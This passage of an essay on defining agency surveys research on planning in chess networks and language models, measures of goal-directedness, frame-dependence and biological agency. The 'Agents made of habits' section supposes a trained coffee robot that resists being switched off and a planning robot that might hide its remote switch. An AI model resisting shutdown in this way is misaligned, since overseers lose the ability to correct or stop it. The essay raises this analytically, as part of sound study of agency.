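Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and their tests followed only the best line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and gave evidence that it considers several lines of play. How it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

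However, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that preferences the network learned in training can override its look-ahead when it chooses a move. A system could therefore contain a search and still act on something else, so a definition based on internal search should also require the result of the search to control the action.

### Planning a word in advance

Language models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, say that a model is planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words before it so that the later word fits. Being able to predict the later word from the model's activations isn't enough to show planning. A probe could probably predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so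 on, but that model doesn't need a plan.

In one of their tests, models from the Qwen-3 family had to predict the next word after "Someone who handles financial records is". The right answer is "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always predicted "a", while the one with 14 billion predicted "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

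The researchers found features inside the models that represent the coming word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made models less likely to choose "an" when it was correct. Making them five times as strong greatly improved the answers where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect when the right answer was "a", probably because models choose "a" by default.

Longer plans were rarer. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku could choose a rhyme such as "rabbit" before starting a line of verse and then write a line that led up to it. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets. The larger models found a rhyme more than half the time and often chose it early, but they didn't shape the rest of the line to suit it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also separates representations that a probe can detect from those that affect the output, and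 investigates where in a model the ones that affect the output are.

These experiments show real but narrow planning. A model that prepares for "accountant" is aiming at a word it will write a moment later. By Ngo's criteria, it has some ability to plan but very little scale, and we can't infer from the experiments that it has goals for anything outside the text.

### Recognising networks that learned from sparse rewards

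Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try to recognise goal-directed systems without finding a particular plan. They compare three ways of generating a policy: picking its actions at random, picking a random reward function and finding a policy that does well on it, and doing the same with a *sparse* reward function, which gives rewards in only a few places. Sparse reward functions are simple to specify, unlike most indicator functions, and reaching their rewards often requires looking many steps ahead.

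A policy's goal-directedness is then the ratio

G(π) = P(π | method aimed at rewards) / P(π | comparison method).

These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of policies from the two methods. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from the first method, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

The experiment used 10,000 random Markov decision processes with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue to goal-directedness was whether a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach. Policies looked more goal-directed when they stayed in the same state less and could reach more states. A rock would therefore score low, but so might a mouse that has reached its cheese and stays there.

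They also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions learned from every token in a text, and others from only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell these versions apart, even when the models it was tested on had been fine-tuned on a different set of problems. It placed the ten-token models between the other two groups.

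This classifier may detect how much feedback a model received rather than its goals. In every version, training rewards the model for predicting the next token. Using fewer tokens reduces the feedback but doesn't give the model a more distant aim.

### Agents made of habits

A strict structural test can also miss systems that pursue ends without searching for ways to achieve them. Hubinger and colleagues say that plants aren't trying to achieve anything and merely follow rules that evolution selected. They contrast plants with humans, whose brains also run goal-directed searches. But one of Ngo's readers pointed out that people often act from habit, instinct or imitation, and a person doesn't stop pursuing a career whenever they act from habit.

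Suppose we train many coffee robots and keep those that deliver the most coffee. A robot might learn to step back when a hand approaches its switch, recharge when its battery is low, and take another corridor when one is blocked. It has no stored goal and never compares plans, so it isn't an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Yet it resists being switched off, as we would predict if we assumed its goal was to fetch coffee.

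A comment on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) offers natural selection as a larger example. When a species spreads into new territory and changes it, natural selection is in a sense controlling distant places through the animals it has shaped. This process is slow but fairly robust, and has no obvious planner. The commenter grants that Wentworth might say natural selection does have a world model and a planning process, but those terms would then cover a great deal.

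A structural test is worth keeping because habits may fail in new situations. Dovetail's *Behavior versus structure* argues that agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't carry over to others, whereas agent-like structure implies that it will. If we fit the coffee robot with a remote switch, its habit of avoiding hands won't stop us switching it off, but a robot that can plan might hide the remote. The difference shrinks as training covers more situations, because the robot acquires more habits. If we find no search inside a robot, we therefore have some reason to expect it to fail in unfamiliar situations, but no reason to expect it to let us switch it off in familiar ones.

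## Whether agency depends on how the system is described

Whether a thermostat counted as an agent depended on whether we included its designers, and a rock's score for wanting cheese depended on which actions we imagined it could take. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no better definition will remove such choices. They describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and claim that anyone who measures it must first adopt a *reference frame*, a set of choices that the system itself doesn't determine.

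Abel and colleagues adapt four conditions for agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and steers its experience according to them. A frame has to include a way to judge each condition. Abel and colleagues' argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work.

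### Where the agent ends

Niels Bohr gave the example of a person wielding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of the agent or as part of the world.

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, shows that calculations can depend on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. A program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image first, and we can treat the shrinking as part of the program or part of the game. Suppose two screens appear equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0, and look identical once shrunk. The program predicts 0.5 for both. That prediction is wrong for each screen if the shrinking is part of the program, but exactly right if it is part of the game, because the two screens then count as one situation with an average reward of 0.5.

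The program behaves the same way under both descriptions, but a standard kind of theorem guarantees it an average reward of 0.5 under one and only −0.5 under the other. The lower guarantee is uninformative when rewards can't be negative. Some quantities therefore depend on where we draw the boundary, although Jiang proves a different theorem that guarantees 0.5 wherever we draw it.

Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection that choosing a boundary only selects which system we are asking about. The objection seems fair, since a person with a stick weighs more than the person alone, but that doesn't make weight a matter of perspective. Abel and colleagues reply that the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

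### Which causes to include

A bird flapping its wings moves itself, but when a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator. To distinguish such cases, Abel and colleagues use Kenton and colleagues' causal experiments, whose results depend on which variables the causal diagram includes.

For example, if the diagram of the mouse on the ice includes the mouse's choice, its position and the cheese, the procedure labels getting the cheese as the mouse's utility. If we leave out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as its utility instead. If we include only the mouse's choice and the weather, the procedure finds no agent.

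But the full diagram is better than the smaller ones, because only it predicts what the mouse will do when we move the cheese, and we can use it to work out what the smaller ones would show. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise accept a simplified model only if it correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Several descriptions can pass such a test, but they can't contradict each other about what will happen.

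### Which goals to take seriously

For the condition about goals, Abel and colleagues use the rationalisation argument. We can say that a broken thermostat, which sets the room to 20 °C whatever happens, has the goal of setting it to 20 °C. We can also say that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Every system's behaviour is optimal for some objective, if only a reward of zero.
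2. So optimality can't separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
3. Anyone who wants to separate them needs a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking whether a goal helps to explain the behaviour.
4. The choice of principle is arbitrary.
5. So whether a system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on an arbitrary choice.

The constant and indicator functions support the argument as far as the third step, but the fourth is much weaker. Some principles can still be better than others even though the behaviour doesn't contain the principle. Suppose one observer says that the mouse wants cheese and another says that its reward is always zero. If we move the cheese to the left, the first observer expects the mouse to turn left and the second has no expectation. An observer who wants to predict the mouse should therefore prefer the first description.

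McGregor and colleagues point out that goals and beliefs of very different character can still fit a single policy, whereas the utilities in the classical theorems are unique apart from fairly simple transformations. They suspect that limits on memory and computation may help show which attributions are better.

### What counts as adapting

In 1963 Lotfi Zadeh, an engineer, observed that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat that heats a cold room and stops when the room is warm is adaptive if we count any change in output, but not if we count only changes in its rule, because the same reading always produces the same output. Abel and colleagues conclude that adaptivity depends on which changes we decide to count.

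That is true, but the two verdicts don't conflict, because everyone can agree that the thermostat responds to the temperature and doesn't learn. Stating the frame here only removes an ambiguity, like asking whether "a tall building" means tall for a house or for a cathedral.

### Relative without being arbitrary

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where this kind of relativity causes no problems. If a passenger walks forwards at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, their speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Each frame has one correct answer, and adding the train's speed converts the first answer into the second.

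Agency has no general rule of this kind. We can sometimes convert a detailed description into a coarser one, but not the reverse. In Jiang's example, we can average the rewards of 1 and 0 to get 0.5, but we can't recover the 1 and the 0 from the average. No known rule converts a score for how briefly a goal describes a system into a score for how well the goal predicts the system. The two scores look more like different quantities, such as height and weight, than like one quantity in two frames.

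A frame can also be false, as when we pretended that the rock could move. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness depends on the observer, but an observer can be wrong about what a system can do.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agency relative to a chosen level of detail and length of time. Under those choices, an agent must be able to stay in existence, hold together as an object, and affect what lies outside it. The paper says that this relativity is "not an arbitrary observer effect", and it compares systems only at the same level of detail and over the same length of time. A plant may do nothing noticeable in a second but a great deal over a summer, so a fair comparison with a mouse has to give both the same length of time.

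Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could provide a principle based on predictive or explanatory power. Other requirements exclude less, such as Biehl and Virgo's consistency test, which even a rock passes.

Judging frames by their predictive power would not give everyone the same answer, because people want to predict different things and have different amounts of computing power. But once two observers agree on which situations to predict and how much computation to use, they can test whose frame predicts better, which comes close to an objective answer. Some frames would still tie because they predict the same behaviour, such as one in which a mouse likes cheese and one in which it hates cheese but always fails to avoid it.

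### Letting the system set the frame

Barandiaran and colleagues wrote their original conditions for agency to avoid relying on an observer. They argue that if an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, that observer is also an agent and needs another observer, and so on without end. They conclude that a genuine agent must define its own boundary and its own norms.

In their account, a set of processes forms an individual if each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. A living cell's chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Some conditions keep this network going and others destroy it, regardless of who observes it, so the cell can fail in a way that a planet following the law of gravity can't. To be an agent, the system must also adjust its exchanges with its surroundings in ways that help maintain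 it.

| What happens | Does the system define itself as an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the interaction serve the system's own norms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A container holds a gas | No | No | No |
| Passive osmosis changes a cell's contents | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits |
| A person with Parkinson's disease has a tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A cat warms her kitten | Yes | No | Yes, for the kitten |
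| A bacterium swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium is acting as an agent. An agent doesn't have to supply most of the energy for what it does. For example, a gliding bird lets the wind carry it, but small movements of its wings determine how it flies.

This principle excludes the rock and the bottle cap, whatever an observer finds useful. It also excludes an ordinary chess program and a self-driving car because they do nothing to rebuild themselves, even though we can predict their behaviour very well by assigning them a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that something non-living could qualify, but only if it had a similar self-sustaining organisation.

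The principle still leaves some choices open. Self-sustaining networks can overlap, and Barandiaran and colleagues include social habits among the processes that could form one. A smoker's habit would then have different needs from the smoker's lungs. The answer may also depend on how long we observe the system, because the parts of an organism decay and regrow at different rates. *A Matter of Time* (2026) therefore includes those timescales in its theory of agency.

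Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether organisms really have goals. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes being an agent from merely behaving like one. In the same article, the theoretical biologist James DiFrisco says an organism's goal is the aspect of fitness that its evolved behaviour serves. He also says the claim that organisms devise their own goals is untestable unless the organisms can report their mental states.

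In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball replies to DiFrisco and his co-author Richard Gawne that natural selection gives organisms goals much as it gives them vision. We may know that foxes evolved to chase hares, but we can't predict from that alone which way a particular hare will turn, because that depends on the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox has come. Ball considers goals as real as melting, which is a real process even though it consists of molecules overcoming the bonds between them.

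Both sides accept that foxes evolved to chase hares, and this history can help us choose a frame. Foxes have the means to hunt because ancestors that caught prey had more offspring. No similar history explains why a rock stays put, so we have a reason to take "catch the hare" more seriously as a goal than "convince everyone that I am a rock".

But selection can favour a goal that doesn't keep the organism alive. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies, which counts as success if the standard is reproduction and failure if it is maintaining the body. Neither standard depends on an observer's opinion, but an observer still has to say which one they are using.

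### Accepting that a falling rock has a goal

In *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), Babcock and McShea call a system goal-directed if it shows *persistence*, meaning that it tends to return to its course after a disturbance, and *plasticity*, meaning that it can find that course from various starting points. A rock falling down a well minimally meets this standard, so they count it as goal-directed.

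They explain such behaviour by a *field*, a larger structure that surrounds a thing and directs it. Gravity directs the rock. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile steers by polarised light in the sky, and it keeps its course over stones and through grass. The beetle needs its brain and legs to move, but only the light directs it. When researchers fitted beetles with shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles couldn't find their way.

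Babcock and McShea reserve agency for goal-directed systems with internal fields that direct their parts. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out, regardless of what that swimmer wants. The other is escaping from noisy children. The noise is external, but the wish for quiet is a state of the swimmer's brain that directs the swimmer's muscles. More layers of internal direction generally mean more agency, so a person has more than a beetle, a beetle has more than a bacterium, and a rock has almost none.

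On this approach, attributing goals to too many things is harmless because the important distinction is a different one. But that distinction has strange results too. It implies that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotation directs its eye. It also implies that a bacterium wandering at random has more agency than one following a trail of food, because nothing outside is directing it. Babcock and McShea accept this and note that the wandering bacterium eventually starves.

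By the same reasoning, a robot whose own random number generator drives its motors would seem to have more agency than the same robot heading for a lamp. That may be a reasonable way to measure independence, but it is little help in working out what a system is trying to do.

The observer's choice of boundary affects agency here too. A scent trail reduces an ant's agency if the ant is the individual, because the trail directs it from outside, but adds to the colony's agency if the colony is the individual, because the trail is then inside it. Babcock and McShea accept that an individual's agency is unclear where its boundary is unclear.

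### Natural kinds and useful categories

A *natural kind* is a category that reflects how the world is divided, rather than what we care about. Gold is a common example, because every gold atom has 79 protons. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a weed is any plant growing where somebody doesn't want it.

An essay on an AI safety forum argues that agency is less a natural kind, like gold, than a convenient category, like weeds. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that saying someone is the same person as before is a convenient summary of other facts, and that this summary can fail in unusual cases. The essay suggests that "agent" may likewise summarise facts about how a system makes decisions and acts on them. Its author worries that if we treat agency as a natural kind, we will assume that real agents maximise utility and see people and animals as failed utility maximisers.

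One reader preferred the philosopher W. V. Quine's less demanding idea of natural kinds, in which a category is natural if it is useful within a scientific theory. By that standard, agency is as natural as many other categories in biology. Another reader replied that evolution and reinforcement learning make agency a natural concept, especially for organisms that can move, sense and manipulate things. This reader agreed that the perfect maximiser is a bad model of such organisms, because real ones rely on loose bundles of evolved and learned habits. The essay's author answered that evolution often produces only what is good enough, so we shouldn't expect it to produce ideal agents.

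The appeal to selection seems right for animals. An animal that can smell food, remember where it was and get round an obstacle will usually leave more offspring than one that can do only one of these things, so the abilities tend to occur together. If we see a mouse go round a barrier to reach cheese, we can reasonably expect it to search elsewhere when the cheese is gone. A category can support predictions like this even if it has no precise boundary.

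The same prediction is more likely to be wrong for machines, because designers can build one ability without the others. A satnav plans routes well but does nothing to reach the destination. But a system that has to finish long tasks despite obstacles needs many of these abilities at once, so training on such tasks may bring them together in machines, as natural selection did in animals.
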